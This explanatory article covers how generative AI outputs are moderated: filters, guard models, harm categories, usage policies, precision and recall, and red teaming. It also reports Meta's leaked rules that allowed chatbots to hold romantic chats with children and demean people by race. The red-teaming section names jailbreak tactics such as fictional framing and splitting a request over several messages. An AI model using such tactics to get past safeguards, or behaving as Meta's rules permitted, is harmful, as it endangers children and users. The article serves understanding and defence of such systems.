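# Content moderation of generative AI outputs and the role of moderators in safety evaluation

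## What moderating generated content involves

Content moderation means deciding, under a written policy, which content a service may produce, show or keep, and acting on those decisions. The practice developed on social media, where users post the content. Companies that offer generative AI, which writes text or makes images in response to a user's instruction (the prompt), now moderate too. Their models can produce hate speech, sexual images of real people or instructions for violence. The companies check prompts and outputs, train models to decline some prompts, and employ people to judge cases that software handles poorly. Before a model is released, people with the same skills try to make it produce harmful content and judge the results.

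### Moderation on social media

A platform starts from a content policy, a set of written rules on which posts it allows, restricts or bans, with definitions and exceptions. The company function that writes and enforces these rules and investigates abuse is called trust and safety. Its professional association, TSPA, describes the usual division of labour in *What Is Content Moderation?*. Policy staff write the rules. Moderators are the people who review content against them. Operations staff manage the moderators and decide how many the platform needs. Engineers and product managers build the review tools and the automation.

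Posts come up for review when software flags them or another user reports them. Software can remove clear cases on its own, and moderators handle those that depend on context. TikTok's *Content moderation* page describes human review in more than 70 languages, with specialised teams for complex subjects such as misinformation. Moderators' decisions are also fed back into the software so that it catches more of the same material later.

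A platform may remove a post that breaks its rules, or leave it up but label it, show it to fewer people or prevent its author from making money on it. TSPA also lists measures against the user, from temporary suspension to a ban or a referral to the police. Some violations are visible only as a pattern, such as one account sending objectionable messages to many strangers. Users can usually appeal decisions they think are mistaken.

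### What changes when a model makes the content

Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, noted the basic difference that an algorithm composes the content, even though a person may supply the prompt. As a result, several familiar parts of moderation stop working.

Unlike a social media post, which does most of its harm by spreading, generated content can do harm without being shared. Bomb-making instructions are dangerous once a single person has them, and a sexual image of a real person wrongs that person even if only the user sees it. Generated content can also do harm that nobody intended. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes harmful content that a user sought with a malicious prompt from harmful content produced in response to a neutral one. In the second case the user is closer to a victim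 than to an offender, so suspending the account would make no sense.

User reports are also much less useful, because a chatbot conversation normally involves only one person. If that person asked for the harmful material, nobody else is there to report it. Hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already confirmed as illegal or banned, misses newly generated pictures because the database has no earlier copy of them. It still works on pictures that users upload, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes using it this way to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

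A generative AI company can refuse a request before any content exists, which a platform cannot do with its users' speech. But the company must then judge the request without seeing the finished content. Gahntz reports that the image generator Midjourney at one time blocked a list of words for the human reproductive system to prevent sexualised pictures, so a user who typed "cervix" got no image, whatever the purpose.

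Some social media companies now have to moderate both the making of a picture and its circulation, because they build AI tools into their own products. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) covers 14 such platforms that publish rules for these tools.

### One request, from prompt to review

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how ChatGPT checks a request for a picture (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards). A language model first compares the request with the content policy, and a request that breaks the policy is blocked. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks all the text and any pictures the user supplied. If it finds a violation, generation stops. Otherwise the generator makes the image, and the same safety model checks it before the user sees it.

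Moderation works in much the same way for text chatbots. An input filter checks the prompt. The main model, which is trained to refuse certain requests, then answers or refuses, and an output filter checks the answer. Both filters are separate from the main model.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains how filtering works for programmers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. A blocked prompt returns an error, and the programmer can change the prompt and try again. A blocked answer normally comes back empty, with a code that names the content filter as the reason. Many applications, however, display an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. In these applications, the service stops sending the answer when the filter flags something, but the user has already seen the earlier pieces. Microsoft's design also puts keeping the service running ahead of checking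 every answer. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error note that the application has to look for.

It is often hard to tell from outside which stage stopped a request. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that the service run by DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot maker, often answered correctly formatted requests with an error code and the words "Content Exists Risk". A worded refusal can also mislead. In the same study's first round of tests on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 103 of 166 refusals concerned the length of the text rather than its subject.

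Instead of blocking a request, a company can also let the conversation continue and change how the model handles it. For example, when a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) detects a likely attempt to make spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing directions that the model receives along with the user's words.

The next step after display is logging. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts, responses and classifier results, and it keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Approved business customers can have their content left out of these logs. But if a scan detects possible CSAM in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review even for those customers.

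Most requests never reach a human reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag conversations and accounts that may be violent or otherwise break the company's rules. Trained reviewers then read the exchange in context, along with relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or find a violation. A violation may lead to a ban, and the user can appeal.

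A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model may run some stages of moderation itself by adding its own filters. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several tools for this, including a free OpenAI service that classifies text and images, and an OpenAI programming kit that lets customers attach checks but leaves the rules to them. OpenAI recommends such precautions but does not enforce them, so two products built on the same model can differ considerably in what they let through.

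### Where a company can intervene, and at what cost

Hao and colleagues identify three places to intervene: the data from which the model learns, the model's own behaviour, and the filters around it.

Removing sexually explicit pictures from an image generator's training data may greatly limit its ability to draw them. But the company has to search enormous collections, usually with software that makes mistakes, and if it changes its mind after training, it has to acquire or filter data again and retrain the generator. Hao and colleagues trained a generator on data from which software had removed as many sexual and violent images as it could, and they still tested the outputs for both.

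Developers commonly change a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample outputs and further training adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. This can teach distinctions that deleting training data cannot, such as the one between explaining the history of a poison and helping someone use it. However, developers need new judgements and another round of training each time the rules change. For smaller corrections, Anthropic can rewrite the system prompt of a model already in use.

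Filters are the quickest to change, because the company can replace one without touching the model. In 2023, Hao and colleagues gave this as their reason for concentrating on filters. But a filter has to run on every request, which adds to computing costs. In some launches, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, as much as 16% of all computing went on safety reasoning, a slow kind of filtering in which a model works through a policy step by step. This kind of filter can follow a revised policy without retraining, but a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate, according to OpenAI's *Technical report: Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. A company that wants both quick changes and accuracy ends up paying for labels as well as computing.

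How much moderation depends on blocking varies with the subject. OpenAI tested GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in its Images 2.5 release, with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. It reports that hateful prompts led to a harmless image 87.7% of the time, and safeguards blocked 11.9%. For sexual prompts, 10.4% led to a harmless image and 89.1% were blocked, so these prompts would have been by far the larger problem if blocking had failed.

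### Recall, precision and false positives

A filter typically gives each item a score and flags items that score above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Microsoft, for example, sorts harmful content into low, medium and high severity and lets customers adjust the level at which the filter acts.

An invented example shows what depends on the choice. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are truly harmful.

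| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 90 of 288, or about 31%.

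Even with a false positive rate of only 2%, more than two in three flags are wrong, because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. If the company raises the threshold, the filter might flag only 70 of the 100 harmful outputs and 50 harmless ones. Precision then rises to 58%, but recall falls to 70%, so 30 harmful outputs get through instead of 10. Too low a threshold leads to over-blocking, the refusal or filtering of content that the policy allows.

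Using two filters in a row can reduce the trade-off. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier with high recall to pick out anything in the area of concern, then a slower model that checks each case against the policy. These figures mean little unless someone has established which items are actually harmful, and companies rely on human judgement for that.

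### Red teaming and safety evaluation

Red teaming is a structured attempt to make a system produce harmful output so that its developer can fix the weakness. Testers imitate malicious users by rephrasing a forbidden request, giving it a fictional setting, or spreading it over several innocent-looking messages. According to *Navigating Trust and Safety in the World of Generative AI*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by two trust and safety executives, OpenAI hired specialists from their field for this work before it released ChatGPT.

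A safety evaluation measures how often a model produces harmful output under defined conditions and how severe that output is. The tester fixes a set of prompts, runs all of them and counts the harmful outputs. Anthropic's tests include clear violations of its rules, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Anthropic uses its own models to grade the answers, with human review as a check. A model used this way in place of a human rater is called a model judge.

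One successful attack in red teaming proves that a failure is possible, but even 50 by a talented tester do not show how common failures are, because the tester did not draw the attempts from a defined set. An evaluation with a fixed set of prompts yields a failure rate, which the developer can compare with that of last year's model. It can miss any trick that its designers did not think of, so testers often add prompts that worked in red teaming to the fixed set.

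Hao and colleagues define a "safe rate" as one minus the share of generated images that are harmful, and suggest setting a minimum both overall and for each type of harm. OpenAI's Images 2.5 test allows a similar calculation. The Sunburst model showed a prohibited image for 1.09% of the adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64% for the previous version, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI cautions that the prompts were deliberately difficult, so the figure does not show how often ordinary users see such images. The test also gives no false positive rate because every prompt was an attempt to break the rules, so a system that refused all requests would have scored 0%, the best possible result.

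### The people involved

Policy writers draft the rules and decide the exceptions, and moderators apply both to real conversations and accounts. According to its *Reviewer training* page, Microsoft teaches reviewers the reasons behind each policy as well as its wording, and periodically checks their decisions for consistency. Raters label prompts or outputs so developers can train or test a model or filter. Red teamers look for ways past the safeguards. Engineers build the filters, and investigators trace organised misuse across many accounts.

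Outside specialists supply knowledge that a company lacks. Anthropic consults experts in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health, who test its policies by giving its models difficult prompts. Before the 2024 US election, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to find out when Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, might give voters outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that directed voters to reliable sources.

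These jobs overlap. A moderator who rules on a flagged conversation also produces a label that a company can use to train a filter, and Gahntz describes human moderators training ChatGPT not to generate hateful language. In its survey of the people behind language models, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts "safety and moderation workers" in a single group, who look for potential harms before release and help to correct them. The paper compares their work with moderation on social media.

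Raters judge the content, but they do not necessarily set the rules. Ziems and colleagues point out that annotators, their word for raters, attach the labels, while a project manager or paying client often chooses which values those labels should reflect. A rater may think a joke is harmless and still have to mark it as hate because the instructions define it that way.

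## Which kinds of content are screened

Filters, raters and moderators all work from a list of harm categories, such as hate or self-harm instructions. OpenAI and Microsoft publish their lists in enough detail to compare. OpenAI's free moderation service scores content in 13 categories, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service grades it in four. The two lists cover much of the same material but divide it differently, and each includes things the other omits.

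### OpenAI's 13 categories

OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for programmers, defines harassment as harassing language towards any target. Hate covers only hostility based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability or caste. Abuse of any other group, such as chess players in OpenAI's example, counts as harassment. Harassment and hate each have a second category for content that also involves violence or serious harm.

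Self-harm has three categories, all of which include eating disorders. The first covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, the second covers a speaker's intention to self-harm, and the third covers encouragement or instructions. The sexual category covers content meant to arouse and the promotion of sexual services, but not sex education. A separate category covers sexual content involving anyone under 18. Violence has a general category and one for graphic detail.

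The last two categories cover advice on breaking the law. The phrase "how to shoplift" would count as illicit. According to OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the same service, the violent version also includes advice on obtaining any weapon.

Only six of the 13 categories work on images: the three for self-harm, the two for violence and the general sexual category. The other seven work only on text, and a picture sent without text scores zero in all of them. A racist cartoon with no text therefore scores zero for hate. A sexual picture of a child can still score highly in the general sexual category, but the result does not indicate that the person is a child.

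### Azure's four categories

Microsoft uses only four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. But it gives content in each category a severity level, which is meant to reflect how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. The categories apply to both images and text, and one item can fall into several at once.

For text, the full scale runs from 0 to 7. Customers can choose a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges neighbouring levels. The image classifier uses only the shorter scale. In its filters for AI models, Microsoft calls these four levels safe, low, medium and high.

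Merging levels can hide an important difference. Microsoft's level 2 examples for self-harm include a sentence about Oedipus stabbing his eyes in despair. Its level 3 examples include a message from someone who has thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The shorter scale puts both at level 2, although the second writer may need help urgently. OpenAI's category for stated intent could separate them.

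| Subject | OpenAI | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Two categories, one for threats; text only | One category; text and images |
| Harassment | Two categories, one for threats; text only | Part of hate; bullying also comes under violence and self-harm |
| Sexual content | One general category for text and images; one for minors, text only | One category, with child sexual abuse at the highest level |
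| Violence | Two categories, one for graphic detail | One category, which includes weapons, terrorism and stalking |
| Self-harm | Three categories: general, intent, instructions | One category, with different levels for experiences, advice and suicide methods |
| Non-violent crime | Part of illicit advice; text only | No category |

The choice of list therefore affects what a business can do with the results. With OpenAI's list, a business can send every statement of suicidal intent to a trained person, whatever its tone. Azure's list makes it easier to allow mild insults and block calls for violence, because its levels rank them by severity. But Azure's four categories don't cover shoplifting advice, so a business that wants to block it will need another tool.

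### What usage policies add

Many harmful uses of a model have no category of their own on either list. Developers cover them in usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such documents.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
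|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans developing, obtaining or using them, including conventional weapons | Bans designing or producing them, and acquiring or selling them illegally |
| Fraud | Bans scams, spam and impersonation | Also names phishing, forged documents and fake reviews |
| Privacy | Bans collecting or profiling people's private data without authorisation | Bans sharing personal information without consent and misusing private data such as health records |
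| Elections | Bans political campaigning, lobbying and election interference | Bans false claims about candidates or voting, faked endorsements and deceptive calls to voters |
| Likeness | Bans using a person's image or voice without consent where it could pass as genuine | Bans impersonation that misleads, but not clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction |
| Copyright and other intellectual property | Bans attempts to infringe it | Bans infringing it |
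| Legal and medical advice | Requires a licensed professional's involvement in tools that give others tailored advice needing a licence | Requires a qualified person to review advice about an individual's case before that person receives it |

A content classifier has trouble with most of these rules because a violation depends on facts outside the text or picture. A fraudulent email about a bank account may be worded exactly like a genuine one. A realistic portrait may be allowed if the subject agreed to it. Advice on how to run a scam would fit OpenAI's illicit category, but a scam email doesn't have to contain any advice. Lists for testing models before release, such as those of the AILuminate benchmark and China's regulators, include some of these subjects.

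The two policies also disagree on what should be allowed. An honest leaflet for a candidate is political campaigning, which OpenAI bans. Anthropic's election rules are aimed at deception and disruption, and contain no general ban on campaigning. With sexual content, Anthropic is the stricter of the two. It bans explicit sexual material and erotic chats altogether, whereas OpenAI's policy bans sexual violence, intimate content made without consent and anything that sexualises minors, but has no general ban on explicit material for adults. (OpenAI can still set tighter rules for a particular product, such as its image generator.)

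Anthropic distinguishes general information from professional advice about one person's situation. A chatbot may explain an eviction law without a lawyer checking the answer. If a business uses the same model to advise a tenant on how to respond to an eviction notice, a qualified person must review the advice first, and the business must tell the tenant that AI helped produce it.

### From a category to a rule

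Moderators and raters need more than a category name such as "hate" to decide what to do with a particular sentence. They need a rule that defines the offence, names the groups it protects, sets out exceptions and separates minor cases from serious ones.

Even the protected groups vary between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both name caste, which Microsoft omits. Microsoft adds personal appearance and body size, and describes its list as incomplete. It evidently protects age too, since one of its examples of medium-severity hate is a claim that old people should not be hired. OpenAI's definition of hate does not list age, so a rater following it strictly would have to consider the same claim under harassment.

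Whether content falls into a category depends on how it treats a subject as well as on the subject itself. OpenAI's violence category covers content that "depicts" death, violence or injury, so a neutral news photograph can qualify. Its illicit category requires advice or instructions, so it excludes a story in which someone shoplifts but could include a passage explaining how to remove a security tag. OpenAI's self-harm category covers content that depicts, promotes or gives instructions for self-harm, although instructions also have a category of their own. Anthropic's policy on graphic violence prohibits promoting, trivialising or glorifying it, so a serious description of a battle can be allowed.

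Microsoft handles part of this distinction through severity levels. For violence, it rates fictional scenes that do not glorify violence as low, instructions for attacking someone as medium, and terrorist propaganda and the planning of attacks as high. Its self-harm scale gives more weight to instructions, rating advice on injuring oneself as medium and suicide methods as high.

Moderation systems can give news, education and fiction a lower severity grade instead of fully exempting them. Microsoft's safe level includes harmful-sounding terms used in education, media, history, medicine and science. Fictional violence usually starts at the low level, so a customer who blocks everything from low upwards will block it. OpenAI's 13 definitions state only one exception, for sex education and wellness. Some rules explicitly deny an exception, such as Anthropic's ban on sexualising minors, "including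 in fictional settings".

Microsoft's documentation confusingly calls the low threshold the "least restrictive" setting, but also says it flags everything of low severity and above, which would make it the setting that flags the most content.

### Why a flag is not yet a violation

OpenAI's documentation shows the full moderation result for one frame from a war film. The frame scores about 0.86 for violence and about 0.38 for graphic violence. The service flags the frame, marking violence as true and graphic violence as false.

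This is correct by the category's definition, since the frame depicts violence. But the score measures the classifier's confidence that violence is present, on a scale from 0 to 1, and not how severe the violence is. A score of 0.86 does not mean that the picture is twice as violent as one that scores 0.43. The hate score is close to zero, but the service does not check pictures for hate, so even a Nazi flag in the background would not change it.

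Whether to show the frame depends on the product's rules. A film archive for adults would probably keep it. An app for young children might block it, or even frames with much lower scores. OpenAI's usage policy bans exposing minors to age-inappropriate violent content but does not ban war films. For this reason, OpenAI tells programmers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

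Text moderation can also flag a refusal if it discusses the harmful subject. For example, a user might ask how to make a weapon, and the model might decline and explain the danger. If the application blocks every flagged answer, the user sees an error instead of the explanation. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns that rules based on particular scores may need recalibration when it does.

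Similarly, when Anthropic's safeguards block a request, the block does not by itself indicate a violation of the company's usage policy. In some fields, including cybersecurity and the life sciences, customers can apply for adjusted safeguards, so the company may allow a request from a verified researcher that it would block from someone else.

### Three borderline requests

Suppose a novelist asks for a chapter in which a man strangles his brother. The chapter fits OpenAI's violence category, which covers any depiction of death, and close physical detail could also get it flagged as graphic violence. On Microsoft's scale, it would be low if the writing does not glorify the killing and medium if the description is graphic. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy bans fictional murder as such, so the reasonable decision for an adult user is to write the chapter, even if a classifier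 flags it.

If the brother dies by poison instead and the novelist wants the murderer to explain how to make it, a working recipe is just as usable in dialogue as in a manual. It would count as instructions for violence under OpenAI's violent illicit category, and Microsoft's entry for violent instructions at medium severity has no exception for fiction. The model could describe the murderer at work without giving the quantities and steps. A narrator who enjoys the killing is a harder case under Anthropic's rule, because raters can reasonably disagree about whether the passage glorifies violence or portrays a person who does.

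A parent writes that their teenage daughter may have swallowed a packet of painkillers, and asks how many are dangerous. OpenAI's category for self-harm intent does not fit because the parent is not describing their own intentions, and the question contains no instructions either. Microsoft's safe level explicitly includes medical contexts and first aid. But someone planning suicide could ask for the same number, perhaps while pretending to be a parent, and Microsoft rates seeking advice on ending one's life as high severity.

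Blocking the question would be dangerous if the emergency is real. The model can tell the parent to call emergency services or a poison centre at once, and describe what to have ready for the call, without giving a lethal dose. This helps the parent but gives little to someone looking for a method. If a company uses Anthropic's model in an app that assesses a particular child's symptoms and decides how urgent the case is, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the assessment before the parent receives it. General information about how a treatment works does not need this review.

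A teacher might ask for a worksheet on segregation that quotes a racist sign from the period. Quoting the sign does not express or promote hate, so the worksheet should pass under OpenAI's definition, although a classifier may still flag the slur. Microsoft rates slurs in research papers, dictionaries and direct media quotations as low severity, so the worksheet would pass a filter set to medium but could fail one set to low. A request to use the same slur to insult a classmate would belong at a higher severity level because its purpose would be to demean.

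Microsoft rates references to the Holocaust and other genocides as medium severity for violence, even when the text does not endorse genocide. It gives historical and educational images of mass killings the same rating. A school that blocks medium-severity content to protect pupils from graphic violence could therefore also block some of its history material, unless it sets up an exception.

### When the written policy is wrong: Meta's chatbot rules

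In all three cases the written rules lead to a defensible answer but are hard to apply. Meta's rules, by contrast, permitted serious harm. On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* disclosed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot behaviour to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's AI products.

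Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report, says that Meta's chatbot rules ran to more than 200 pages and that its legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved them. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A chatbot could praise a child's attractiveness, and one approved example was addressed to a shirtless eight-year-old, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

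Other rules also combined a ban with a wide exception. Meta prohibited hate speech but let its chatbot demean people based on protected characteristics, for example by writing a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It allowed false stories about real people if the text carried a disclaimer, and its example was an article alleging that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection. The chatbot's pictures could show a boy punching a girl but not one girl impaling another. The chatbot had to refuse requests for a naked picture of the singer Taylor Swift, but could answer a request for a topless one with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

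These rules had the definitions, age limits, exceptions and worked examples that raters need to make consistent decisions. But a rater who followed them carefully would have approved a chatbot's romantic message to a child, and a filter trained on those labels would have learned to allow such messages. Because the rater had applied the policy correctly, checking the decisions against it would not have revealed a problem, so someone had to question the policy itself.

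The document said that its standards did not necessarily describe ideal or preferable answers, so Meta may have meant them as an outer limit. That does little to defend the passages on children, because even an outer limit should exclude such content. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that there is a moral difference between a platform letting a user post troubling material and producing it itself. She was puzzled that Meta would permit the passage on race and intelligence.

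Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples involving children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and said that such conversations should never have been allowed. Meta removed the examples after Reuters sent questions. Stone said that the company's policies already prohibited content that sexualises children, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised the other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to release the updated document. It did not comment on the race, royal, Swift and violence examples.

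Several departments had approved the document, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation of a simple error. The office of Senator Markey, a US Democrat, also pointed out in a letter to Meta that the document repeatedly used examples involving children, although Meta says it does not allow children on its platforms. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, demanded every draft and final version of the standards. He also asked for the enforcement instructions, classifier specifications and guidelines for evaluators, which would show how Meta had put the written rules into practice.

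Business Insider later obtained revised guidelines that Meta's contractors were reportedly using to train the chatbots. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that the guidelines bar romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one. They also bar advice to minors about romantic or intimate physical contact, and anything that enables, encourages or endorses child sexual abuse. The chatbots may still discuss abuse as a subject, so they need not refuse a child who wants to talk about it.

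In October 2025, the heads of Instagram and of Meta's AI work announced further changes (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). Parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, or block particular characters. They would also see the topics their children discussed with the chatbots. Teenagers already had access only to a limited group of characters focused on subjects such as education and sport, and Meta was using software to identify teenagers who claimed to be adults.

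Meta also adopted a new standard for answers to teenagers, inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over. Parents know these ratings, but films don't reply to viewers, so raters still need separate rules for chatbots that flirt or give personal advice. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. Teenagers could still use its general AI assistant. In April, after an agreement with the MPA, the US film industry's association, Meta added a correction saying that the MPA had not helped write Meta's settings, did not endorse them and did not rate content on Instagram.

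## How text is screened

Companies often screen millions of messages with a guard model, a language model trained or instructed to classify prompts and responses against a content policy. Some use smaller classifiers, which need less computing, or larger models that work through a written policy before classifying a message.

### From a message to a decision

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the full procedure for Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The guard receives one long block of text that describes the task, defines nine categories such as violence and self-harm, reproduces the conversation and specifies the form of the answer. It assesses only the latest message, from either the user or the chatbot, and uses the earlier ones as context. It labels the message "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial" and names a category. For a chatbot's message,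 it also states whether the response is a refusal.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. A developer can read the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" at the point where the model is about to give its verdict. Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.60 by the sum of the two gives a score of 0.75.

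Other guards output a probability for each category instead of words. Their developers attach a small layer, called a classification head, to a language model. The head converts the model's internal values into one raw number z for each category, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1: pᵢ = e^zᵢ / Σⱼ e^zⱼ.

A guard flags a message when the score reaches a threshold. *PGuard* (2026), by another Alibaba team, describes a guard with a separate threshold for each category. The thresholds also differ between prompts and responses, and between plain text and text with images. A score of 0.75 could then trigger a flag for self-harm but not for insults. What happens next depends on the application, which can report the message, stop the answer or steer it in another direction.

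Developers have to test a guard on labelled examples to learn how its scores relate to real errors, as the PGuard team did to set its thresholds. A score of 0.75, for example, does not mean that three in four such messages are harmful.

A business can adjust Qwen3Guard more simply, by treating cases labelled "controversial" as either unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To create this label, the team trained a strict and a lenient version of the guard on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, then applied the label to cases that the two classified differently.

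### Three ways to supply the policy

The oldest of the three designs is a classifier with fixed categories, such as OpenAI's free moderation service. Developers collect thousands of examples, label them according to a policy and train the classifier on the labeled examples. As OpenAI points out, the training data doesn't include the policy itself. The classifier learns the rule from what the harmful examples have in common, so it may handle satire badly if the examples contained little of it.

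Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, popularized a second design. Its developers took a general language model, which already understood much of language, and trained it to follow moderation instructions that include a list of categories. The input can also define the categories, but training largely fixes their meanings. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls such models "prebaked".

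Qwen3Guard belongs to this group. Its team used more than 1.19 million training examples, many of them written by language models. Several Qwen models voted on the labels, and the team checked the results against a small set labelled by people. The team also paired harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

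The third design is a reasoning model that receives a policy written by the operator along with the content to check. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, and anyone can download and run it. A gaming forum could write a rule on posts about cheating and apply it the same day. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts.

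OpenAI recommends that the operator write the policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and short examples of borderline cases. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person. In early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the model could give reasonable results with about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same request reduced accuracy slightly.

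An operator can ask the model for only a 0 or 1, or for the number of the broken rule and a short reason. A moderator reviewing the case can use the reason to see which clause the model applied. But OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can include invented material that does not reflect the policy, so the moderator still has to check it against the policy's wording.

Because gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy, *AprielGuard* (2025) had to supply one before comparing the model with other guards. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) later introduced a set of policies for teenage users, written as prompts that developers can give to the model.

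A model given a written policy may still misapply it. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten general language models and five guard models that accept custom policies, and found them "far from reliable". They had particular trouble when one rule depended on another or when a policy introduced a new concept. Checking the rules one at a time helped, but it requires running the model more often.

*AdaGuard* (2026) shows how much screening results can vary with the policies and examples. On one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, an older general model, was too strict. It caught 93.8% of the violations, but only 69.3% of its flags were correct. On another test, it was too lenient, catching 74.9% of the violations, with 88.9% of its flags correct. On the first test, it identified exactly the right rules in only 52.7% of cases, which would matter to a company that has to tell users which rule they broke.

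### Accuracy, delay and cost

Researchers usually summarise a guard's accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only if both are high. The table gives F1 scores for all three designs on two public sets of prompts. OpenAI released one set in 2022, and the other, ToxicChat, contains real users' messages to a chatbot. The scores come from *PGuard*, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* and OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

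| Guard | Source of its rules | OpenAI 2022 set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PGuard (GRU version, on Qwen3.5-9B) | Fixed categories | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Trained category list | 79.5 | 53.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Trained category list | 73.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | Trained category list | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | Trained category list | 81.3 | 82.8 |
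| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Operator's policy | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Operator's policy | 82.9 | 79.3 |

Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode raises its score by more than 12 points on both sets. On a third set, Aegis, the same switch lowers its score from 91.4 to 76.0. Aegis's labellers had a stricter idea of harm, so these tests partly measure agreement with a particular policy. OpenAI also had an advantage on its own 2022 set because it gave gpt-oss-safeguard its internal policies to apply.

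Small gaps in scores mean little because test conditions also differ. For example, the PGuard team measured a score of 63.6 for Qwen3Guard on ToxicChat in strict mode, about five points below the figure Qwen3Guard's developers report.

Models that screen text against a written policy do much worse when they have to apply several policies at once. OpenAI's internal test counts an answer as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy. On this test, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was correct 46.3% of the time and OpenAI's Safety Reasoner 52.2%. By this standard, a model with an independent 90% chance of being right on each of seven policies would pass only 48% of the time.

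Delay depends largely on how many tokens a guard model generates. *RealGuard* (2026) measured a delay of 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3, which generates about three tokens per verdict, and 62 milliseconds for the larger Llama Guard 4. Roblox Guard, from the gaming company Roblox, took 244 milliseconds and generated about 54 tokens. It was also more accurate, with an F1 score of 81.4 on responses, compared with 65.1 and 64.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 4, respectively. Differences in training could account for some of that gap.

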